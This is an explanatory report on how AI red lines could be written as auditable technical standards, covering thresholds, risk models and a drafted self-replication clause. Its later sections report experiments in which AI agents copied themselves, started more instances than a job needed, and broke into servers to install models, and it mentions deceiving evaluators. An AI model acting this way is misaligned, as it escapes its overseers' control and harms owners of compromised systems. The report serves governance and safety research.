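# AI red lines in technical standards: what they would have to specify and which bodies could develop them

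## What AI red lines and technical standards are

An AI red line is a prohibition on a use, behaviour or capability of artificial intelligence that applies however large the expected benefit. Most safety rules, by contrast, balance harm against usefulness. Governments accept some road deaths, for instance, because people need to travel. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign for an international agreement on such prohibitions, uses the term for what is "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances".

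A technical standard is a document of common rules or methods that experts have agreed by consensus in a recognised body. Following it is voluntary unless a law or a contract requires it. Some standards are very simple, such as the one for A4 paper, which sets little more than the ratio of a sheet's sides, while others set out complete procedures for testing a medical device. Red lines and technical standards are both relevant to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models and the systems that companies build on them. A red line constrains a developer only if an inspector can tell whether a given system has crossed it, and scientists and politicians usually word red lines in ways that don't make this possible.

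### Prohibitions on people and prohibitions on machines

A use red line binds the people or organisations that use AI, while a behavioural red line limits what an AI system itself may do, whatever its user asks. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, written by a group of experts that includes the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, illustrates both with surveillance. The European Union's AI Act sets a rule about use when it restricts how people may use AI-based video surveillance. But an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, might be given a legitimate errand and tap into a stranger's webcam because the pictures would help. A behavioural red line would forbid this surveillance even though nobody asked for it.

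The distinction between use and behavioural red lines affects enforcement. Russell and the other contributors expect governments to police uses mostly after the fact, through penalties, as they do with other human conduct. For behaviour, they expect design requirements before release as well, depending on how severe the harm is and whether anyone can prevent it. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a commentary on the OECD's AI policy site, goes further. It compares behavioural red lines to the safeguards that keep nuclear plants from melting down, and argues that developers should have to show in advance, with high confidence, that their systems will comply even when a user tries to trick them. An auditor applying a standard can check a use red line largely by looking at an organisation, its records and its permissions, but must examine the AI system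 itself to check a behavioural one.

Published lists mix the two, and they also include capabilities. Under behaviours, the Global Call's organisers list a ban on developing or deploying systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves" without human authorisation. That wording restricts the developer, and it covers a model that is able to copy itself even if it never does. An evaluator has to look for different things depending on whether a red line forbids the act or the ability, and the lists seldom distinguish carefully between them.

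### From Beijing to the Global Call

An early list that later proposals keep citing came out of a meeting in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. It was the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series that brings together leading scientists from China and the West. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, 24 experts signed the joint statement, among them the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao and the former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains five lines, which the signatories called non-exhaustive:

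- Autonomous replication or improvement. A system should have no ability to copy or improve itself unless a human explicitly approves and assists. Creating a new system of similar or greater ability counts too.
- Power seeking. A system should not act to increase its own power and influence "unduly".
- Assisting weapon development. A system should not substantially raise anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or breach the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
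- Cyberattacks. A system should have no ability to carry out, on its own, attacks that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm.
- Deception. A system should have no ability to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about how likely or able it is to cross any of the other four lines.

The ban on deception protects the other red lines, because testers learn very little from a clean result in tests on replication or weapons if the model can fool them.

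The signatories said developers should show convincingly, by experiment, quantitative guarantee or mathematical proof, that their systems will not cross the lines. They also wanted access to global markets to depend on an international audit of each country's rules. They proposed no methods for testing a system against the five lines, but asked that such methods exist before there was a meaningful risk of a crossing. IDAIS's later *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* repeated the demand that developers demonstrate compliance, this time to domestic authorities.

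The idea reached a much larger public on 22 September 2025, when the journalist and Nobel Peace laureate Maria Ressa announced the Global Call at a high-level United Nations meeting in New York. The French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley organised it. The launch release, Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), reported more than 200 prominent individuals and 70 organisations as signatories. The campaign now has more than 300 such individuals and 90 organisations. Some signatories, including a co-founder of OpenAI and Anthropic's chief information security officer, work at companies that such an agreement would bind.

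The campaign asks governments to agree on "clear and verifiable" red lines by the end of 2026 and to have them operational, with robust enforcement, by then. The red lines should build on existing frameworks and on voluntary promises, such as those that AI companies made at the Seoul summit in 2024. The campaign does not endorse any specific red line. Its organisers give examples, such as bans on giving AI nuclear launch authority and on systems that nobody can shut down once humans lose control of them, but they leave the definitions to "scientific-diplomatic dialogues".

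That choice made a broad coalition possible, since a person worried about engineered pandemics and a person worried about social scoring could sign the same text. It also postponed the harder task of deciding where the lines run. The organisers report that participants in six workshops across five countries repeatedly identified the same six areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive hacking; lethal autonomous weapons; mass manipulation; and children's safety. This is some evidence of common ground, but a pro-red-lines campaign had gathered the participants, and agreeing on an area of concern is much less than agreeing on where to draw the line within it. In late November 2026, with the deadline weeks away, the UN Secretary-General was still asking member states to develop a framework for AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres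 calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

### How a technical standard works

The Global Call's organisers want any future treaty to include auditable verification as well as a list of prohibitions, and they suggest that an international body could develop standardised auditing protocols. Standards organisations routinely write such protocols. Two of the largest, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), jointly publish AI standards through a subcommittee, SC 42. Their drafting rules show what form a red line would have to take in a standard.

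ISO/IEC (2021) define a standard as a document that a recognised body has approved, after its members reached consensus, and that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics "for common and repeated use". Certain verbs in a standard have fixed meanings. "Shall" marks a requirement, which is a criterion that can be verified objectively and that a company must meet to claim conformity. "Should" marks a recommendation, which is a course of action that the drafters think suitable. ISO/IEC 23894, on managing AI risk, is guidance of the second kind. NTIA's *Role of Standards* (2024), a US government analysis, points out that it says top management "should consider" how to communicate AI risk policies to stakeholders. A company whose managers never consider this has not breached the standard. A standard would therefore have to state a red line as a requirement, using "shall not".

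It would also have to meet the rule on verifiability, which allows only requirements that somebody can verify. This excludes phrases such as "sufficiently strong", because they are subjective. If no known test can confirm a product's reliability in a reasonably short time, the standard may not specify that reliability, and a manufacturer's guarantee is no substitute. Much of the Beijing statement would fail this rule, because "unduly", "substantially" and "serious" are similarly subjective. The signatories were addressing governments and had no reason to use testable terms, but somebody has to replace those words before an auditor can use the text.

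ISO and IEC also prefer performance requirements to design requirements. In their example of a table, a design requirement would be that it has four wooden legs, while a performance requirement would be that it stays upright under stated loads, which leaves the maker free to choose the legs. For AI, a design requirement might be that a model has no internet access, and a performance requirement might be that it does not copy itself under stated conditions. Performance requirements stay applicable longer as technology changes, but they cost more to check. ISO and IEC acknowledge in their drafting rules that performance tests can be complicated, expensive and slow, and that for some products, such as pressure vessels, somebody must also inspect the manufacturing process.

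A technical standard is not binding until an outside authority makes it so. A legislature can do this by referring to the standard in a statute. The European Commission, for example, has asked the European standards bodies to write standards for the AI Act, and it expects companies to show compliance mainly by following them. Buyers can also require compliance with a standard, without a law. *AI governance and standards* (2025), a paper from the international business association ICC, lists procurement requirements among the tools for governing information technology. A government department could refuse to buy a model that lacks a certain test report, and the model's developer could put the same condition in its contracts with its own suppliers.

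NTIA observes that standards bodies hesitate to settle disputes about values and may not be equipped to. Many of their documents therefore explain how to measure a risk without stating how much of it is too much, so a company can comply while running a risk that the public would find intolerable. NTIA concludes that norms and compulsion have to come from separate legal or regulatory requirements. On that view, governments decide what to prohibit, and standards provide the means of checking compliance.

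### Four kinds of standard

A red line would draw on several types of standards. Terminology standards, such as ISO/IEC 22989 for general AI concepts, define terms so that people use them consistently.

Management-system standards govern how an organisation runs its processes. The AI example is ISO/IEC 42001. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from standards devoted to risk alone because it covers all of a company's processes, of which risk management is only one part. An auditor who certifies a company against ISO/IEC 42001 examines its procedures, so the certificate does not establish what a particular model can or cannot do.

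Test-method standards set out how to measure something so that different laboratories get comparable results. A mature example comes from biometrics, the recognition of people by face, fingerprint or voice, which now relies heavily on machine learning. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* gives the principles for measuring error rates, and buyers use it to check whether a product performs as the contract requires.

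Performance standards specify which result counts as a pass. Test methods, which specify how to measure that result, often come from separate organisations, although the AI Standards Hub's *Standards at a glance* puts both in one class. *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2021), written by the FIDO Alliance, an industry group, for certifying login devices, sets the pass criteria and refers to the ISO/IEC document for the testing. The criteria can therefore change while the method stays the same. Biometric Update, a trade publication, reported that a draft of the US government's digital identity guidelines cut the permitted false match rate, the share of comparisons in which a system accepts the wrong person, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000.

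Improved technology was part of the stated reason for that change. Standards writers commonly set a pass mark near what good products can achieve. Advocates of red lines want to reverse this approach. The commentary on the OECD's site argues that the required level of safety should follow from what humanity needs for its protection, even if no developer yet knows how to reach it. A committee made up largely of companies that would have to pass the test may find it strange to be asked to work this way.

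For frontier AI, most of this material is still missing or too general. Ziosi and colleagues find that existing international risk standards have a mature vocabulary and structure but are often abstract, and that their drafters did not have frontier models in mind. In January 2026, the US standards institute NIST still listed terminology and testing methods among the areas where AI urgently needs standards (NIST, 2026).

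### Why "no AI may replicate itself" is not yet auditable

Self-replication is among the easier red lines to define because it involves identifiable actions, but an auditor could not start work from the sentence "no AI may replicate itself." An ISO editor would first change the verb, since the drafting rules forbid using "may not" to express a prohibition, but the harder problems would remain.

A red line on self-replication is open to interpretation. Replication could mean that a model copies its weights, the numbers that make it up, to a machine outside its developer's control. It could also mean that a model starts a second instance of itself on the same server to finish a job faster, which is far less alarming. The existing texts also differ. The Beijing statement covers the creation of new systems of similar ability, while the World Economic Forum's version mentions only copies. The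 Beijing statement requires human approval and assistance, while the Global Call's organisers require only authorisation, so an agent that copied itself with permission but without help would break only the Beijing rule.

Somebody then has to decide which tools the model has during the test, how long it may try, and whether the evaluator tells it to copy itself or waits to see if it does so unprompted. The first approach measures ability and the second measures behaviour, so a model that passes the second test by not copying itself could still fail the first by doing so when told to.

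The prohibition allows no copies at all, but a test cannot show that a model will never make one. If a model makes no copy in 100 independent runs, the evaluator can conclude with 95% confidence only that the true rate under those conditions is below about 3 in 100. That bound is too weak for a system that will run millions of times. A standard would have to state how many runs are enough and how small a remaining probability it accepts, yet accepting any probability is in tension with a prohibition that nothing may outweigh. Nuclear regulators, which the OECD site's commentary presents as an example to follow, do accept a small remaining probability. They require operators to prove that the probability of failure is extraordinarily low before a plant starts up. Neither the Beijing statement nor the Global Call contains such a figure for self-replication.

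## How a red line differs from a risk threshold, a capability threshold and a warning level

A risk threshold is a ceiling on the probability of harm of a stated severity, such as a maximum acceptable chance of self-replication. Governments and developers also set other kinds of limit on frontier AI, and their terms vary. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site about discussions around the 2025 AI Action Summit, there are no universally accepted definitions. A standard needs definitions because a developer's duties depend on which kind of limit its system has reached. The invented examples below all concern attacks on power grids.

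| Limit | Example | What the developer must do on reaching it |
|---|---|---|
| Red line | No AI system shall attack a power grid | Stop, whatever the benefits |
| Risk threshold | The yearly chance that the model enables a week-long blackout shall stay below 1 in 100,000 | Lower the risk or withhold the model |
| Capability threshold | The model can break into a replica of a grid's control system | Put stated safeguards in place or hold the model back |
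| Warning level | The model completes half the steps of that break-in | Test more closely and prepare the safeguards |

Since no test can show that the chance of a grid attack is zero, an auditor needs a risk threshold as well as the red line. Nobody can directly observe a probability as small as 1 in 100,000, so the developer works out which capability would push the risk above the risk threshold and makes that its capability threshold. The warning level gives the developer time to build safeguards before a model reaches the capability threshold.

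A capability threshold describes a model without its safeguards. The *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, defines such thresholds as capabilities at which a model may pose unacceptable risk "absent mitigation measures". Risk also depends on factors outside the model. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes capabilities as sources of risk rather than risks in themselves. The risk from an unchanged model can rise because more criminals use it, or fall because electricity companies repair their systems. A developer can therefore stay below its capability threshold and still exceed its risk threshold.

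### Absolute and conditional prohibitions

At the Seoul summit in 2024, AI companies promised to identify the thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated". That qualification makes a prohibition conditional, because a developer may release a model with a dangerous ability once its safeguards are good enough. An absolute ban on the ability would rule out release regardless of the safeguards.

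The two rules also work differently when safeguards fail. Suppose users find a way around the filter that stopped a model from helping with attacks. Under the conditional rule, the developer is now in breach, even though the model has not changed, and must repair the filter or withdraw the model. It can do so if the model runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall weights that people have downloaded. Under an absolute ban on the ability, a developer that complied would have no model with that ability to release.

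ISO and IEC give an engineering reason to prefer the stricter rule. In *Safety aspects* (Guide 51, 2014), they instruct standards writers to put inherently safe design first, guards second and information for users last. Even well-designed guards can fail, and people can defeat them. A model that lacks a dangerous ability is inherently safe in that respect, whereas a model that has the ability but sits behind a filter depends on a guard.

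An absolute ban on an ability can also prevent beneficial uses. A model that finds flaws in software helps defenders repair them as well as helping attackers, and a ban on this ability would deny it to both. Jackson and colleagues trace the idea of AI red lines partly to the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which prohibit these weapons rather than manage them. But the treaties leave chemists and biologists free to work for peaceful purposes. Similarly, an absolute ban is easier to defend for an act, such as attacking a power grid, than for an ability that has many other uses.

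### Tolerable risk in aviation and nuclear power

Safety engineers seldom aim for zero risk. ISO and IEC define risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and tolerable risk as the level that people accept "in a given context based on the current values of society". They define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. On this view, every product has hazards, and some risk, called residual risk, remains after protective measures. A manufacturer identifies the likely users, the intended use and the misuse it can reasonably foresee. It then estimates the risk from each hazard and reduces that risk until it is tolerable.

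In Guide 51, ISO and IEC let drafters set the tolerable level of risk by balancing absolute safety against what is achievable and considering cost. They also expect drafters to review the level when new technology makes further reductions affordable. A red line rules out this balancing. A committee that applied Guide 51 this way would turn a red line into a risk threshold, unless an outside authority had already fixed the tolerable level.

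AI researchers often cite aviation as the model for a numerical target. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) write in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) limits catastrophic accidents to fewer than one per billion flight hours, which they convert to one in 114,155 years of flying. The FAA's own guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), applies this figure separately to each catastrophic failure condition, meaning each type of failure that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that the goal for all of an aircraft's systems together is less than one accident per 10 million hours. Engineers assume that about 100 failure conditions could cause such an accident, so each may contribute one accident per billion hours. The target for the whole aircraft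 is therefore 100 times looser than the figure in AI papers suggests.

The FAA's binding regulation requires a catastrophic failure condition to be "extremely improbable" and forbids any single failure from causing one. The one-in-a-billion figure appears in the FAA's non-binding guidance, where an estimate up to three times higher can still count as on that order. The FAA also considers a calculation alone generally insufficient evidence because the analysis is too uncertain.

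The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) instead compares the risk from a nuclear plant with the risks people already face. For an average person living nearby, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. The NRC set a matching goal for cancer deaths. It published both goals in a policy statement, not a regulation.

British nuclear regulation comes closer to a red line. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that the regulator treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those figures, the operator must make the risk as low as reasonably practicable, taking cost into account. Above the upper figure, no benefit justifies the risk. A government could define an AI red line in the same way,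 as a probability of harm that no benefit justifies.

It would have to choose the figure itself. Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* compares nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, and finds that government agencies commonly set the acceptable level of risk and companies have to prove that they meet it. AI developers have mostly decided for themselves what level of risk is acceptable and whether they meet it.

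### Pairing a measure of danger with a measure of control

Campos and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation SaferAI, propose a way for developers to use a risk threshold, which they call a risk tolerance, in their daily work. They translate it into two measurable indicators. A key risk indicator, such as a model's score on a set of hacking tasks, is a proxy for the danger. A key control indicator, such as how often testers get past a model's refusals, is a proxy for the strength of the safeguards. The developer then sets a rule that if the risk indicator reaches one level, the control indicator must reach another.

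Setting any two of risk tolerance, model capability and strength of controls determines the third. A more capable model needs stronger controls to stay within the same tolerance, and a stricter tolerance requires a less capable model if the controls stay the same. Few safeguards exist for the gravest risks, so Campos and colleagues expect that developers will mostly have to limit capability. A developer that cannot reach the required level of control must pause development until it can. The conditional rule then has the same effect as a prohibition until someone finds a sufficient safeguard.

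To illustrate the pairing, Campos and colleagues give a hypothetical rule based on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. A developer whose model scores 60% must maintain a specified level of security, so that the yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage stays below 1%. This security protects the model from theft but would not stop a customer from tricking the model into helping with an attack. The framework therefore has separate control indicators for containment and for deployment. It adds a third type for models so capable that tests can no longer show them to be harmless. The developer of such a model must show that it will not cause the harm it could cause. In early 2025, Campos and colleagues knew of no method that gave strong assurance of this for large language models.

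The 60% would be arbitrary without a risk model, a step-by-step account of how harm could occur, with a probability for each step. Campos and colleagues suggest asking an expert panel which task an AI model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large company by 10 percentage points. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of developers' published policies, likewise requires developers to justify why meeting the control threshold keeps the remaining risk below the tolerance. A developer that states no tolerance still sets one through the safeguards it chooses, but outsiders then have difficulty examining it.

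### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 groups a year attempt some catastrophe, each with a one-in-a-million chance of success. The chance that one succeeds is about 1 in 10,000 a year. A new model multiplies each group's chance by ten, which raises the total to about 1 in 1,000, an increase of 9 in 10,000. The government allows a model to add no more than 1 in 100,000 a year. That is one-ninetieth of what this model adds, so safeguards must stop about 98.9% of the assistance.

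For N attempts a year, an unaided chance p, a multiplier m and a ceiling C, the share that safeguards must stop is:

1 − C / (N × p × (m − 1))

The formula assumes that every group tries to use the model, that a group stopped by the safeguards still has its unaided chance, and that the probabilities are small enough to add together. Only the unaided chance changes in the next table.

| Unaided chance per attempt | Risk the model adds per year | Share that safeguards must stop |
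|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 9 in 1,000 | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1 million | 9 in 10,000 | 98.9% |
| 1 in 10 million | 9 in 100,000 | 88.9% |
| 1 in 100 million | 9 in 1 million | None |

Nobody has good data on the unaided chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. Two competent experts could easily give estimates that differ by a factor of 100. In this example, one would demand a filter that stops 98.9% of the assistance, while the other would see no need for a filter.

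The number of attempts could also change. If the model's reputation led another 100 groups to try, and they continued without its help after it refused them, they alone would add 1 in 10,000 to the annual risk. That is ten times the ceiling, and even a perfect filter would not reduce it.

The result also depends on what the government means by "added". Ziosi and colleagues found that developers measure added risk against various baselines, including their previous model and competitors' models. If developers only have to compare each new model with the previous one, ten models in a row could each add just under 1 in 100,000, together nearly doubling the original risk without any of them breaking the rule. A standard would have to set a fixed baseline, such as the risk before any such model existed.

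### Whether capability thresholds should come from risk thresholds

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, a paper that shares its title with the OECD article, recommend that companies set risk thresholds first and use them to derive capability thresholds. The companies would then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding what to build and release. The case for doing so has five premises:

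1. An ability matters to public safety only because it changes the probability or severity of harm.
2. Anyone who sets a capability threshold therefore makes a judgement about acceptable risk, whether or not they write it down.
3. It is better to write the judgement down, because outsiders can then challenge it and a regulator can apply the same one to hacking and to pathogens.
4. A risk model can connect the two thresholds. An analyst describes how the harm would come about, estimates each step, and works back to the level of ability at which the total would pass the ceiling.
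5. Evaluators can measure abilities more reliably than they can estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

The first four premises support basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds. Because of the fifth, Koessler and colleagues do not yet want companies to base decisions directly on risk estimates. They would give the estimates a larger role as the estimates improve, and they consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set the ceiling on risk.

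Sceptics can accept the first three premises and reject the fourth. The Frontier Model Forum points to the lack of historical data, the possibility of entirely new kinds of failure and the difficulty of modelling how people and technology interact. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can hide uncertainty and give a false sense of precision. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of the OECD and several research centres, still found it unclear which specific thresholds would be appropriate.

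Aviation practice gives the sceptics some support. The FAA exempts certain emergency evacuation equipment from its probability targets, because so many factors can lead to an evacuation that nobody can determine its probability. It instead requires particular design features or demonstrations of reliability. An AI standard could likewise prescribe safeguards without deriving them from a number.

Defenders of risk thresholds can answer that a company that chooses a capability threshold by intuition is still guessing at the risk, without stating the guess. They can also point to recent progress in risk modelling. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, compare two methods, one of which was developed by Malcolm Murray of SaferAI and colleagues. It splits a scenario into the frequency of attempts, the chance of completing each step and the size of the damage. Murray and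 colleagues take a baseline for these numbers from historical data and ask experts how a model with a given benchmark score would change each one. They then run repeated random simulations to produce a range of risk estimates. Researchers have applied this method to nine cyberattack scenarios and found that AI increased the estimated risk across types of attack.

The second method, which Jackson helped to develop, uses a Bayesian network, a map of causes in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. This addresses a serious weakness of most current risk models, which treat their inputs as independent. An attack with three independent steps, each with a 1 in 10 chance of success, succeeds 1 time in 1,000. But if a single skill gets the attacker through all three steps, the attack succeeds up to 1 time in 10. Larger networks require many more estimates, however,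 and experts struggle to provide good ones.

Several contributors to this comparison had built the methods it reviews, so their list of unsolved problems deserves particular weight. Benchmarks can show that a model has an ability, but not how likely anyone is to use it. Incident records seldom show whether AI played a part. As attackers adopt AI, researchers will find it harder to observe unaided attacks, which they need as a baseline. Jackson and colleagues still argue that building a risk model is worthwhile before anyone trusts its numbers, because it reveals hidden assumptions and the steps at which most attacks fail.

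That is a good answer to anyone who thinks risk models are useless, but it does not give a standards committee a probability on which two laboratories would agree. A workable compromise is to publish the risk model in the standard as the reason for a capability threshold, and have the auditor test the capability.

### Warning levels and training compute

A developer that discovers a dangerous ability only when a model reaches the capability threshold may have no time to build safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) states that developers typically use two types of threshold in sequence. Developers use thresholds to decide when they need further assessment or safeguards, and when to pause or restrict their work.

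The gap between a warning level and the threshold above it has to allow for progress between tests and for abilities that the testers fail to bring out. Suppose the threshold is a score of 60%, scores can rise by 15 points between tests, and testing can understate a model's ability by another 10 points. The warning level should then be no higher than 35%. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires a safety margin of this kind, but Ziosi and colleagues found that developers often leave it out. Reaching a warning level does not breach the red line, but a standard could make the response compulsory, so that a developer who ignored the result would fail an audit.

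Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, can give an even earlier warning because a developer can estimate it before training begins. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶. Compute is an indirect measure of risk, since it roughly predicts a model's abilities, which in turn roughly predict the risk it poses.

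The relationship between training compute and ability also changes over time, because researchers keep finding more efficient ways to train models. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, an ability that took 10²⁵ operations today would take an eighth as many in three years, and a developer could produce it while staying well below the legal figure. Developers can also improve a finished model with better prompts and tools, or let it compute for longer before it answers, and none of this adds to the training total. Cheaper hardware also lets more developers exceed the figure, including some whose models are far behind the frontier.

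Regulators can therefore use compute to decide which models to examine first, if they keep the threshold up to date. The AI Act allows the European Commission to change its compute threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. Compute is much less suitable for a red line, because a fixed limit on operations would eventually permit dangerous models while still prohibiting harmless ones.

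## What a red-line standard has to specify

A red line should be detailed enough for an auditor to apply without asking the drafters what they meant. Some prohibitions suit that level of detail better than others. The World Economic Forum group proposes three criteria for choosing red lines: clarity (the prohibited behaviour is well defined and measurable), obvious unacceptability (a violation would cause severe harm and plainly offend social norms) and universality (the prohibition holds across contexts, countries and periods).

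Some of the group's examples fall short on clarity or universality, as its members acknowledge. Whether advice on a weapon of mass destruction is effective depends on what the user intends and already knows. Defamation law differs between countries. The group's ban on physical attacks by AI may exempt regulated military use, which would make it less universal. Self-replication is a clearer example because it leaves traces on computers.

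However, researchers in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describe a "specification problem": the more precisely somebody defines a threshold, for instance as a benchmark score, the less well it captures the danger it was meant for. They were discussing AI that automates AI research, but the same problem has arisen in experiments on self-replication.

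### What researchers have counted as self-replication

In December 2024, Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* that two AI systems had already crossed that line. They counted a trial as a success if the system created a separate, working copy of itself with the same functions and without human help. They built agents from two models that anyone can download, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, and told each to "replicate yourself as a running instance on the local device". The Llama agent succeeded in five of its ten trials and the Qwen agent in nine of ten, and neither ever refused.

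The instruction allowed the copy to run on the same machine as the original. The team then set a harder task in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025). The agent had to log in to a separate simulated computer with credentials it was given, move its weights there and start the copy. Of the 32 systems tested, 11 succeeded at least once in ten trials. One of them used a model of about 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a personal computer.

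The British government's AI Security Institute reached a calmer conclusion in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which defines self-replication as models creating new copies of themselves "without being explicitly prompted to do so". The institute's benchmark, RepliBench, has 20 evaluations of separate skills, such as passing a bank's identity checks or buying computing time. On 11 of them, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models exceeded 60% by summer 2025. The institute still judged models unlikely to replicate under real conditions, partly because they struggled with the later steps. It had also seen no model try to replicate spontaneously.

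An agent that copies itself when told to has therefore crossed the red line by the Fudan team's definition, but has only shown a skill by the institute's. *SOCK*, another benchmark (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025), is stricter and also requires that the system be able to keep replicating across different computing environments.

*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested what agents do when nobody mentions replication. Each agent ran an overloaded online service and could relieve the load by starting more instances of itself. Claude Sonnet 4 and a Qwen 2.5 model both did so in all ten trials. But Claude started 20 instances in total and never more than the job needed, while Qwen started 66 and exceeded what the job needed every time. A test that measured only whether the agent replicated would have given both models the same score.

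In May 2026, the research group Palisade dropped the assumption that the agent already has access to a second machine. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which agents were told to break into a weakly protected server and install a working copy there. Excluding runs in which the model refused, the most successful open model managed this in 33% of attempts. In one run, it spread from a computer in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes, after a single prompt. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts, against 6% for Opus 4, which Anthropic had released nine months earlier. However, Claude had no access to its own weights and installed a Qwen model instead, which does not count as self-replication under Fudan's definition.

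### Narrowing the grey zone

*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* describes a way to settle such disputes. Policymakers, regulators and experts first identify what is definitely acceptable and what is definitely unacceptable. They then work through cases in the grey zone until the ambiguity is negligible.

For self-replication, a company's nightly backup of its model's weights is clearly acceptable, while an agent breaking into a stranger's server and starting a copy there is not. A first draft of the prohibition might use the World Economic Forum group's wording, that AI systems "must not autonomously create copies of themselves". The following cases show where this wording needs changing.

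An agent that runs a nightly backup that includes its own weights is copying itself, so the first draft would forbid a harmless and useful task. The drafters could follow the Fudan team and prohibit only working copies, but an agent could then send its weights to an outside server for someone else to start later. A better test is whether the responsible organisation approved the destination. The second draft would therefore forbid an agent to store or start a copy of itself without authorisation.

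An authorisation for an agent to launch instances of itself has to state how many it may run. With a limit of three instances on a company's own servers, for example, a fourth would be a breach. If Zhang and colleagues had authorised only the instances the job required, Claude Sonnet 4 would have complied and the Qwen model would have broken the rule in every trial.

Copying weights under instruction is harder to classify. The word "autonomously" does not help, because the Fudan team applied it to agents that were following an order. A behavioural red line applies whatever the user asks, so a user's instruction does not by itself authorise copying. Approval has to come from people with authority over both the weights and the destination. Someone who moves a downloaded model between two home computers has both, but a customer who tells a commercial model to leak its own weights has no authority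 over them. Under this rule, the copying in the Fudan trials was authorised, so it demonstrated an ability without breaching the red line.

The phrase "copy of itself" also leaves gaps. In some of Palisade's runs, the agent downloaded the required weights from a public website instead of copying them from its host. A model can also reproduce without copying its weights. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, asked nine flagship models to write a program that trains a tiny language model to output the same program, so that the cycle can repeat. Five succeeded. In another test, a small pre-trained model taught a successor, which inherited only part of its knowledge. Hintze considers this method infeasible for large models at present.

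The IDAIS statement's ban on creating systems of similar or greater ability would cover a well-taught successor, but not the weaker Qwen model that Claude installed. The drafters can close that gap by extending the ban to any model that can work as an agent. This would leave out Hintze's tiny replicators, which can only reproduce. But an agent would then need permission even to install an assistant on a customer's server. A standing authorisation could cover such routine work.

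The table compares the resulting draft with the two earlier definitions.

| Case | Fudan definition | UK institute's definition | Draft clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent makes a scheduled backup in the company's vault | No | No | No |
| An agent starts a second, authorised instance when told to | Yes | No | No |
| An agent starts ten instances unprompted, with permission for three | Yes | Yes | Yes |
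| A user tells an agent to send its weights to an unapproved server, where they stay unused | No | No | Yes |
| An agent, on instruction, breaks into a server and installs another company's model | No | No | Yes |

### The remaining parts of the clause

A complete clause has to define the prohibited act and specify who must comply, how a tester checks compliance and what happens afterwards. The draft below is illustrative, and its figures are invented.

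| Part | Draft for self-replication |
|---|---|
| Who is bound | The developer and every organisation that runs the agent |
| Systems covered | All AI agents, including their tools; Annex A identifies those that need testing |
| Prohibited act | Storing or starting its own model, or another that can work as an agent, without authorisation |
| Threshold and baseline | One copy more than the number authorised in writing beforehand |
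| Test conditions | The tools, prompts, time limits and number of runs in Annex B |
| Confidence required | 95% confidence that the breach rate is below the figure in Annex B |
| Burden of proof | On the developer; an inconclusive test counts as a failure |
| When the duty applies | From the first training run with access to tools, for as long as the organisation runs the agent |
| After a breach | Automatic shutdown, notice to the regulator within 24 hours, and an independent test before restart |
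| Exemptions | Tests on isolated computers |
| Revision | A technical committee may change the annexes but not the prohibition |

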